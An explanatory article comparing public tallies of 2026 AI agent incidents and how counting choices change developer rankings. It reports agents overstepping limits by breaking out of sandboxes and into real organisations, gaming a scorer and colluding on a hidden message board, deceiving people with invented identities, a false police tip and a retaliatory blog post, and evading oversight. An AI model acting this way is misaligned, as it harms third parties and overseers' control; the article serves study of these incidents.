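# Public tallies of AI model misbehaviour and real-world intrusions: what leaderboard-style tracking can and cannot show

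## What are these tallies, and what happened in 2026 to start them?

Felony Bench is a satirical website that ranks AI developers by how many times their AI agents have interfered with outside organisations or people. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. On 21 August 2026 the scores were 8 for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 8 for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, 1 for Meta, and 0 each for Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot. The site is one of several public records of such events that people started or extended in the summer of 2026, after developers and a British government institute disclosed that agents, mostly under test, had entered or attacked real computer systems. It is also a tally because it adds up its entries into a score for each developer, unlike a plain list such as a news timeline.

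The X user Felpix made the site and credits another user, @Sauers_, with the inspiration. It parodies benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems on which developers compete for high scores. Its bars run from "Most illegal" to "Least illegal", above a note that reads "Higher is... you decide." The word "felony" is part of the joke, since none of the eight rows in the table cites a charge or a conviction. However, the AI policy publication Transformer argued in *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* that some of the agents' actions would probably be federal crimes if a human had done them.

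The press still quoted the site's total. *AI Models Linked to 17 Autonomous Hacking Incidents During Security Tests*, a short MENA Startup Digest item that credits TechCrunch, called the site satirical but put its total in the headline. The headline is slightly wrong, because one of the 17 incidents did not happen during a security test. A man in Australia wanted a place in a gym class, and his assistant, an agent running on an Anthropic model, removed people ahead of him on the waiting list.

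Felony Bench counts unique instances in which AI agents affect third parties. It does not count cases in which an agent only escapes from a test environment. The site names two such cases that it leaves out, one involving Moonshot's model Kimi K3, which the firm Frontier Security reported, and one involving ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. Moonshot therefore has a 0 despite the reported escape, and Alibaba has no bar in the chart. The site does not define "unique", and a different reading of the word would give different totals from the same table.

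The scores have also changed, and the August figures predate a very busy September. The text describing the site's preview image still had OpenAI at 7 when the page itself had 8, presumably a leftover from an earlier count. Google's 0 went out of date on 18 September 2026, when the company confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who collects these cases on his blog under the tag "accidental-cyberattacks", joked that Gemini had "finally caught up" on the ranking, but he gave no new score. Google's score would be 3 if the site treated these three companies as it treated Anthropic's three in July.

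### The tests behind most of the entries

Most of the August entries come from cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise. The tester gives the agent a fictional scenario and hides a piece of secret text, the flag, on another machine on the network. The agent has to break into that machine and retrieve the text. A run is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. Developers carry out a great many runs. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its past cyber evaluations and found three incidents, spread over six runs.

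Because the agent's job in such a test is to attack, testers normally put it in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no route to outside systems. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a legal commentary, reports that OpenAI's sandbox had one link to the outside, through third-party software, and that the models found a vulnerability in that software and used it to get out.

As Transformer pointed out at the time, that was the only real breakout among the cases public by early August. Anthropic's three incidents and a further one at OpenAI happened because Irregular, a testing lab, had mistakenly left test environments connected to the internet. Irregular works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, as Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body among the disclosers, had deliberately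 given its agents internet access. It is easy to confuse deliberate access with a breakout. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) complains with some justification that "rogue" is an anthropomorphism that hides the important issues, yet he lists the AISI case among three in which agents evaded their sandboxes.

Safeguards are the classifiers and monitors that a developer adds to a released model, for example to block requests for help with hacking. Testers often switch them off because, if an attempt fails while a classifier is running, they may not be able to tell whether the model couldn't do the task or the classifier stopped it. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* explains that AISI disabled the developers' classifiers to measure maximum capability. That maximum also matters outside the laboratory. Transformer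 notes that some customers, and the developers' own employees, already use versions without the safeguards, and that open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) may soon be as capable and have no safeguards.

The arrangement relies heavily on the sandbox. OpenAI reduced the guardrails on its models because it was relying on isolation to contain them, so the models had weaker guardrails when the isolation failed. AISI's agents had internet access and no cyber classifiers, and Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they started attacking real targets. However, switching off a classifier does not undo a model's training. The models AISI tested deceived people despite training meant to make them behave as their developers intend, which included instructions against deceiving people.

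### The episodes in order of disclosure

The main episodes became public on the dates below, which come from the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) unless another source is cited.

- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, five days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.
- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises.
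- 4 August: AISI reported 19 instances, in 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, in figures that Willison quotes from its technical paper.
- 4 August: OpenAI reported another break-in, this one from an Irregular test in which the invented name of the target matched a real domain; the date is Felony Bench's.
- 5 August: Meta confirmed that one of its Muse models had hacked another company during a test run by Irregular.
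- 9 August: the Australian gym booking, again on Felony Bench's dating.
- Early September: four researchers reported that OpenAI agents had been using public wikis as message boards, and Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, put the edits to one small German wiki at 15,000 to 18,000.
- Mid-September: three of those researchers reported an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, the public repository of software packages for the Ruby programming language, as Willison relates.
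- 18 September: Google confirmed the three Gemini break-ins, which dated from May and came from a test run by Irregular.
- 24 September: Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made public that an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, on 18 June.
- 25 September: OpenAI said that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, and that it had found no evidence of a compromise.
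- 28 September: Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported failed attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada, which it could not confidently link to OpenAI.
- Early October: the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, found that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis, tried without success to exploit a note-taking tool and generated heavy traffic, according to the statement that Willison quotes.
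- 9 October: Anthropic reported that an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and, as Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* adds, that a model had submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped short of submission.
- 23 October: Anthropic published a review of the most serious AISI case, in which its model Mythos 5 had invented identities to get malware approved, and said the model was very hard to turn away from the attack once it had begun.
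- By mid-November: the research organisation Epoch AI reported, in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), three October events in which agents probed its site and impersonated its staff during an outside alignment evaluation, without reaching private data.

The incidents were disclosed in a very different order from the one in which they happened. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a Transluce investigation, dates the RubyGems attack to between 5 May and 18 June, the wiki activity to between 24 May and 22 June, and the Hugging Face attack to between 9 and 13 July. It also found agents routing traffic through a public web-security service from at least 6 March. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April and Google's was in May. The Hugging Face attack, where nearly every account starts, was therefore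 one of the later incidents. It was the first the public heard of, and it prompted some of the searches that found the others, including Anthropic's review of its runs.

The kind of event also changed. In early August it was fair to describe the incidents as cyber evaluations gone wrong, as both the Transformer and Mondaq commentaries did. By October that description no longer fitted, because some incidents involved agents that nobody had asked to attack anything. The wiki agents had been doing web research tasks. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) describes agents that probed data providers during routine retrieval. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out.

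The incidents in the chronology vary enormously in severity. Moody reproduces figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that about 700 agents worked together on the Hugging Face attack. The police tip, by contrast, went into a spam folder. Headlines obscure or exaggerate these differences. Big Technology's *Here's Everything OpenAI's Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking* (2026), another running list, lists OpenAI's agents as having hacked into Australia's "universal health insurance system". The agent reached some non-public files through a portal for aggregate statistics, and the Australian government said that it had reached no personal information. Anthropic's October report led to Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026) and a New York Times story about agents that tried to fill out visa forms. The forms,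 20 of them according to the newspaper's sources, were incomplete, and nobody processed them.

OpenAI's own list is much longer than any public one. The company has notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have bypassed their security controls or otherwise affected their websites or services, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026). A notice can cover something quite minor, so these are not necessarily 100 break-ins, but the figure suggests that August's count of 8 was early and incomplete.

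### Two questions to put to a score

Someone who sees the counts 8, 8, 1, 0 and 0 may want to know what happened: which systems the agents reached, when, and whose agents they were. Or they may want to know whose models have a greater tendency to do this sort of thing. Tendency here means how likely a model is to take a given kind of action in a given situation. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) start from the Hugging Face attack and go on to this second question. It is the question that matters to someone choosing between models, and readers are likely to ask it when they see a ranking by developer.

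A tally and a benchmark can rank the same companies in opposite order. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a benchmark called CheatBench that measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts on set tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives the probability of cheating as 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and for DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Anthropic tied for the worst score on the August tally and Google had nothing recorded against it, but on CheatBench an Anthropic model did best and Gemini was close to the bottom.

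Both can be right, because cheating on a set task need not affect any outsider. The model versions also differ, since Meta's entry reportedly involved Muse Spark 1.1, two versions before the one in the CheatBench figures. More importantly, CheatBench gives its models tasks and reports how often they cheat, while Felony Bench has columns for company, number of felonies, description, date and source. It has no column for exposure, meaning the number of runs or hours of use in which each developer's agents could have reached a real system.

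## What does each public record count?

In November 2026, one public record that covered the Hugging Face attack had 20 items and another had about 18,935. The gap comes mostly from differences in what each record includes. Felony Bench includes only cases in which an agent affected a third party, whereas the largest record also includes news stories about an airline's job cuts. The six other main records, from smallest to largest, are Simon Willison's blog tag, METR's catalogue of agent incidents, a list of cyberattacks by people who used AI, a British count of misbehaviour that users post on X, the AI Incident Database, and a news monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A tracker from the AI security company Gray Swan looks similar, but it reports the results of a test.

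### Two short lists of agents going too far

Willison created the tag "accidental-cyberattacks" on 5 August, when he had seen enough cases to need a way to track them, and he also added it to his posts from July. His definition covers incidents in which an AI lab was testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and the model inadvertently attacked another organisation for real. The tag had 20 posts on 25 November.

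The 20 posts do not correspond to 20 separate incidents. At least five are about the Hugging Face attack, and one of those just quotes the chief technology officer of Modal, the cloud company whose customer left open an endpoint that the agent used during the attack. A single post of 30 July covers all three of Anthropic's incidents. Some posts don't report an incident. One announces a podcast, and another reproduces a joke from a file on Hugging Face's website, in which the company tells visiting agents that a well-known hacking benchmark is free to download and that there is "no need to hack us".

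Willison also applies the tag more broadly than his definition allows. He includes the agents that used public wikis as message boards, although they were doing web research, not a cyber evaluation. In late November his newest tagged post was from 10 October, so someone relying on the tag would have missed Epoch AI's report about its own website. The total of 20 is the number of times he had something to post. None of this is a fault in a blog, and the tag is a good way to find a knowledgeable programmer's explanation of the main cases, with links to the original documents.

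METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses a stricter definition, under which an incident qualifies if an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. It doesn't require a victim, so an agent that cheats on a programming task and lies about it can qualify without touching any outside system. METR had 44 such incidents in mid-June 2026. It began collecting them for its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The 44 don't include the July break-ins, because the first disclosure of the summer came a month later.

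METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests of what models can do (capability evaluations), which it ran on models that the companies had shared with it. It found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and kept the ones that looked most interesting after what it calls "a quick and ad-hoc review". Another 24 incidents came from public documents. An AI agent searched for them, and METR included every individual incident described in enough detail. Of these, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards, the documents a developer publishes about a new model and its tests, and 3 were in an OpenAI blog post. Companies taking part in the assessment shared the last 2 anonymously.

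At least 21 of the 44 incidents in the catalogue come from Anthropic, largely because Anthropic publishes detailed accounts of them. METR doesn't use the catalogue to rank developers, and it would be a mistake to do so.

METR leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. When a model misbehaves in such a test, a critic can always reply that the researchers tempted it into doing so. METR's own 18 cases come from ordinary hard tasks where nobody was trying to get the agent to cheat. METR believes most of the 24 public cases happened during real use.

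The catalogue has two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives breaking out of a sandbox and acquiring resources the agent was not meant to have as examples of overreach. Its examples of deception are lying to users, erasing evidence and choosing an approach because the agent is less likely to get caught.

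Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier, based on how hard it would have been for a human to achieve the same thing (for overreach) or how hard it would have been to discover reliably (for deception). Appendix D of the Frontier Risk Report contains the full rubric, the prompts and the score of every incident. Seven of the incidents come from Opus 4.7's own system card, so the model graded some of its own misbehaviour.

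In 25 of the 44 incidents the agent both overreached and deceived. In 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. In none of the 44 did it effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every case. These findings are the most useful evidence about severity in any of the six records because they show how far agents are known to have gone. They don't establish how often agents go that far, and METR warns that it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

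### Attacks that people carried out with AI

*AI Hacking Incidents* tracks attackers' use of AI, which is a different subject even though the title sounds similar. Each entry is one operation that an AI provider, a security firm, a government or the press has made public, and in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. As of 17 November 2026, it listed 289 cyberattacks since January 2023, 177 of them from 2026.

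In these cases a person wanted the attack, and the AI did what its user asked. For example, someone targeted the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong with a deepfake video call. In METR's cases the agent did something its user did not want. A perfectly obedient model could never appear in METR's catalogue, but criminals could use it for many attacks that *AI Hacking Incidents* would list. Developers deal with criminals by refusing their requests and banning their accounts, but these measures do not stop an agent from exceeding a legitimate instruction.

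The two subjects are easy to mix up because the site also sorts attacks by how much of the work the AI did. It classes 25 as attacks that the AI ran on its own, 67 as semi-autonomous and 197 as cases in which AI assisted a human. "On its own" describes how the work was divided, not whether the AI had permission, and the attacker may have wanted it to act that way. The first two groups together made up none of the 27 attacks in 2024, 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. This is a large change in how attackers are reported to use AI, but it isn't evidence that agents have become less obedient.

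The grades measure the strength of the evidence that AI was involved:

- Confirmed (146 attacks): the provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI, and has evidence such as the provider's usage data or recovered prompts.
- Strong (110): a credible security firm or agency infers it from traces, such as comments in the code that look like a language model's.
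- Suspected (33): AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

The grade therefore does not measure harm. The site lists an attempt to impersonate the chief executive of LastPass, a password manager, as confirmed, but lists a Hong Kong romance-fraud syndicate that used deepfakes as only suspected. Of the 289 attacks, 201 have one independent publisher, and another 31 have only another incident database as a source. The site names a model in only 119 cases, so a ranking by developer would leave out most of the list. Its maintainers acknowledge the limits and call their figures "counts of published reports". The list is a reasonable place to find out which attacks have a public link to AI and how strong the evidence for that link is.

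### The study behind the fivefold rise

Reports in 2026 that AI misbehaviour had risen fivefold in six months were based on *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which counted incidents that users had posted on X. The researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and a fund of the UK AI Security Institute paid for the project. The study covered five months, not six, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, and the fivefold rise compares the last month with the first.

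The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the model's developers or users intend. It counts "scheming-related" incidents, a broader category that requires only one half of that definition. An agent can therefore qualify by openly ignoring an instruction to stop, as one did while deleting and archiving hundreds of emails from its user's inbox.

To collect the incidents, the researchers searched X for posts that named an AI product or company, contained a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction, and included either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. They wanted transcripts of what the user and the AI had written, because a transcript is better evidence than a complaint. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. The researchers then had a cheap language model remove the clearly irrelevant posts and keep any doubtful ones, which left 183,420.

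Claude Opus 4.6 then read each of these posts with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. Unlike the earlier instructions, these told the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. A score of 5 required clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, with a mundane explanation less plausible. Only 895 posts scored 5 or higher. Because several people may post about one event, the researchers merged posts that had similar wording, or that matched in product and type of action within 60 days, and checked 14 viral incidents by hand. They also removed incidents that came from experiments, which left 698 incidents.

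Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum to qualify, which still allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. With a minimum of 6, the count would have been 182. The incident that scored 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice.

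The scoring was fairly reliable in the researchers' own check. Two people scored 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. But the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, and agreement may well be lower on the borderline posts that make up most of the total.

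The study found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Growth in posting about AI explains only a small part of this. The researchers checked it against two baselines and found that posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, while posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

Other explanations for the fivefold increase remain possible. Several coding agents and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal agents, came out during those months, and people who give agents more to do will see more of them go wrong. Users may also have become better at recognising and documenting bad behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list these possibilities and say that their method can't compare one model's tendencies with another's or reliably track changes in them. Motive is also hard to establish, because an agent that deletes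 the wrong files may have misunderstood the request. The researchers acknowledge that the more severe harms in their data, such as deleted databases, are hard to attribute to scheming. The study is good evidence that behaviour previously known mainly from experiments also happens in ordinary use, but the fivefold figure is much weaker evidence that models got worse.

The same centre now runs a continuing version, the Loss of Control Observatory. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that it recorded 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 for 2026 so far. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), software developers posted most of the year's cases. The original study counted 319 incidents in the 32 days up to 12 March. Unless the method has changed since, July was a return to the late-winter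 level after a quieter June, rather than the record presented in The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026).

The study excludes tests, so it would leave out the Hugging Face attack and most of the other entries that Felony Bench had in August. The Australian gym booking meets the study's criteria, and the Observatory lists it. The records overlap least on the summer's famous break-ins.

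### Press reports under numbers and in clusters

The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects press reports and files them under numbered incidents. It covers AI harm in general. One incident concerns a former police officer in California who used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing, and another concerns layoffs at Meta. The numbering had reached at least 1846 by 28 November 2026.

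The database's *AI agent system developers* page lists the Hugging Face attack as incident 1604, with 12 reports. Anthropic's July disclosure became three incidents, 1627 to 1629. Each has 16 reports, presumably because the same articles covered all three. The AISI tests are one incident, 1633, with 4 reports. The gym booking, the Meta break-in, the Medicare portal and the RubyGems attack each have their own number. The page also lists attacks that people directed, including one in which hackers with suspected links to China reportedly used agents against Taiwanese government systems. Someone who wants only the cases of agents acting without permission has to read the entries to find them.

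In these listings, the database records who developed the system, who deployed it and who suffered harm, but gives no severity score. One organisation can have several roles. For example, the Hugging Face incident lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and one of the parties harmed. Nearly every title contains the word "reportedly", which is a sensible precaution in a collection of press reports.

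The database dates incidents inconsistently. It dates the Hugging Face attack to 11 July, when the attack was under way, but all three Anthropic incidents to 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed them. The earliest of those happened in April, so a chart of incidents by month would put it three months late. The number of reports is also easy to misread because it measures press coverage. The database works best for finding what journalists wrote about a particular event. It is less suited to finding everything that happened, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their own incidents there.

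The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* does something similar automatically and on a much larger scale. Software groups news articles that seem to be about the same event, and an AI writes a summary and explains why the event counts. An incident is an event in which AI has led to harm, and a hazard is one in which it plausibly could. On 12 November 2026, the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. One of the ten entries dated 10 November was about an agent that had entered somebody else's system. The others included a job-loss forecast for Germany and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components.

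Clustering the news also gave the summer's break-ins several overlapping entries:

- 28 July: *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* covers the Hugging Face attack.
- 5 August: *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* merges events involving Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI.
- 10 August: *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* returns to hacking by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models, because US lawmakers had demanded testimony from the companies' chief executives.

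Within two weeks, the software thus wrongly combined separate events into one entry and gave the same events another entry when a new kind of story appeared about them. Similarly, the monitor has an incident dated 10 November for Australia's Medicare breach, which took place in June. The news on 10 November was that the government would set up an AI regulator.

*Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers the Loss of Control Observatory's figures for July, so the monitor lists the Observatory's more than 300 reported incidents as a single incident. The monitor also includes attacks by people, such as the one in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026).

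The AI-written text also contains errors. The summary of 5 August credits AISI with revealing all the incidents in the entry, although Meta and Anthropic had each confirmed their own incidents. The explanation beneath it calls the event a realised incident but also notes that there was "no successful harm". The OECD labels the monitor a beta version and asks people not to present its contents as the organisation's official views.

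The monitor is still useful for following what the world's press writes about AI harm. The OECD also compares its count with a total, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues did with posts on X, and reports that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. However, that total is a number of news events and doesn't measure how much people use the systems.

The six totals can't be added together, because the same event often sits in several records and the units don't match.

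| Record | Latest total | What one entry is | Where entries come from | Grading | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willison's tag | 20 (25 November 2026) | A blog post | Willison's own reading and writing | None | Anything he doesn't post about |
| METR's catalogue | 44 (mid-June 2026) | An incident in which an agent acted against its user's intention | METR's evaluations (18), public documents (24), companies (2) | Severity, on two scales of four tiers | Tests designed to elicit misbehaviour |
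| *AI Hacking Incidents* | 289 (17 November 2026) | An attack by people who used AI, or may have | AI providers, security firms, governments, press | Evidence of AI use: confirmed, strong or suspected | Attacks that nobody wrote up |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 (12 March 2026) | An incident, after merging duplicate posts | Posts on X with an image or a chatbot link | Credibility from 0 to 9, with 5 needed to qualify | Experiments and tests |
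| AI Incident Database | Numbering up to at least 1846 (28 November 2026) | A numbered event with reports attached | Mostly press reports | No severity score in the listings | Events without a published report |
| OECD monitor | About 18,935 (12 November 2026) | A cluster of news articles | Automated news feed | Incident or hazard, with an AI-written explanation | Events that didn't make the news |

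## How does one episode become one entry, four or nineteen?

The unit of counting can also change within a single record. On 21 August, Anthropic and OpenAI each had 8 points on Felony Bench, and 11 of those 16 points came from two episodes (connected series of events with one origin): an AISI test in late July and the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month. The site gave Anthropic 4 points and OpenAI 2 for the AISI test, and gave OpenAI another 5 for Hugging Face. Other reasonable ways of dividing the same events can put either company ahead.

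### AISI's 19 actions

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. Seven models made 122 runs, including 43 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI left the cyber classifiers off and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 runs went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Staff catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 over nine runs and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol in one run. AISI lists none for the other five models, which had 44 runs.

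In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. It invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code, and it sent harmful files to real people. A human maintainer spotted the code and refused it. AISI found no harm from any of the 19 actions, although it says that several came close to causing harm and didn't only because somebody was alert.

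A commenter who had read AISI's technical report listed seven things the agent did in that run, under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). They include researching the maintainers, hiding its identity, attacking the project, setting up an email account and sending targeted emails. Each is one of the 19, but they all served one plan, and it would be just as natural to call them one attack.

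AISI warns that the 19 "were not separate incidents" and attributes them mainly to one sustained line of activity by one agent. Seven is less than half of 19, so AISI is presumably also counting the later agents that reused accounts and files the first one left behind.

The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI (2026) describes in a post of 4 August, are bundled differently from the seven in the Mythos run. The first covers at least three things. The agent reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public, tried to get around account-recovery and request limits, and registered accounts with outside providers. In the second, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, but the setup didn't work, and there is no evidence that anyone's system contacted it. If someone split the first action as finely as those seven, OpenAI's 2 would become 4.

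Calling these actions unsanctioned is also AISI's judgement. The prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but it did not specify how they could use the internet. The security technologist Bruce Schneier read the prompt, which AISI published, and thought the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. If only breaches of explicit instructions counted, many of the 19 might be excluded. The number therefore depends on whether an agent should have understood that it was not allowed to invent people to deceive a volunteer. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would not need to be told this.

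Felony Bench counted the 2 actions by OpenAI's model as 2 points and the 17 by Anthropic's as 4. Its four descriptions for Anthropic are unauthorised use of GitHub credentials, a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install), an email campaign and the exposure of a malicious server. They differ from the four behaviours that AISI's report highlights, which include hidden instructions aimed at other AI systems and an offer to collaborate with other agents. The site seems to have grouped the 17 actions by kind, which is sensible and also gives OpenAI 2, because its model's two actions were of different kinds. However, the site doesn't follow this rule elsewhere. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July scored 3, one for each company, although all three were the same kind, "compromise of internal accounts".

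Counts like these are also easy to misreport. Two days after AISI published, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, attributed 15 of 17 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5. The correct figure is 17 of 19. Someone had probably subtracted OpenAI's 2 from 17 instead of 19.

### Hugging Face: 700 agents and 5 points

The Hugging Face attack grew out of ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it. Some had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and many of those agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 later joined the attack.

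These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They had far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They also say that a small part of the activity was missing from their data. The 1,200 and the 700 are therefore approximate, but much better evidence than a company's unaided account of its own incident.

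Hugging Face counted actions instead. Its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 that the agents took over four and a half days and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of these actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI's technical report says that agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected to the tests. Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), said the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

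Felony Bench gave all of this 1 point. The other 4 points are for the compromise of "internal accounts at four companies". In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had got into four accounts on four services, using credentials already exposed publicly. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage. They only read the other two and did not use them in the attack on Hugging Face. Felony Bench's count is right, but its wording is wrong, because these were accounts with a service and not necessarily internal accounts of the company that ran it. One of the services was Modal, which told Axios that the vulnerability was in a customer's code and that its own infrastructure was not compromised (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026).

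So the two accounts that agents merely looked at brought OpenAI 2 points, twice as many as the break-in at Hugging Face.

In the same update, OpenAI also mentioned "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations". Felony Bench has no row for these, although they seem to fit its rule as well as the four accounts do. Adding even one would have broken the tie. OpenAI's technical report, which came out after the 21 August copy of the table, describes a further case from May, in which agents used exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence of a link with the July attack. The May case would add one to a tally of episodes but nothing to a tally of victims, since Hugging Face is already on the list.

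### Counting the same table again

The table below counts the events in the August copy of Felony Bench again, using different units. Google and Moonshot are at 0 on the site and remain at 0 with every unit.

| Unit | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felony Bench's own score | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Rows in its table | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Its score, with Hugging Face and the four accounts as one incident | 8 | 4 | 1 |
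| Its score, with the AISI test as one incident per developer | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Its score, with both changes | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Organisations entered, including services where agents used a customer's account | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Organisations entered, own systems only | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Episodes, with events from one test environment as one episode | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Unsanctioned actions in the AISI test | 17 | 2 | None reported |

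Rows are the easiest unit to count and probably the worst. OpenAI has four rows because the news about Hugging Face came out in two parts, first the attack and then the accounts. If OpenAI had disclosed everything on one day, it might have had three rows, the same as Anthropic.

Organisations are a better unit, since most people who hear that a model "hacked" someone want to know how many victims there were. But counting them requires deciding what it means to enter an organisation. Hugging Face clearly qualifies, and so does the owner of the real website that an OpenAI model broke into during a test by Irregular, which makes 2. If using a customer's account counts as entering the service, the four services bring the total to 6. A count of 3 is also defensible, because the agents broke into the application of an unidentified Modal customer.

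Anthropic's 4 consists of the three companies in its July disclosure and the Australian gym. Without the gym it is 3, which is still more than 2 and less than 6. The AISI test adds nothing to either developer's count because the agents did not get into any organisation. The closest they came was when a member of the public who suspected the malicious code ran it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's paper that Willison describes. Counting GitHub as a service whose accounts the agents misused would add one to each developer's count and not change the order.

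The total number of organisations affected is harder to establish than the number for each developer. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported a case in which a target's invented name matched a real one, in tests run by the same contractor. The two models may have broken into the same website. If so, the website would belong in each developer's count, but adding the two counts would include one victim twice.

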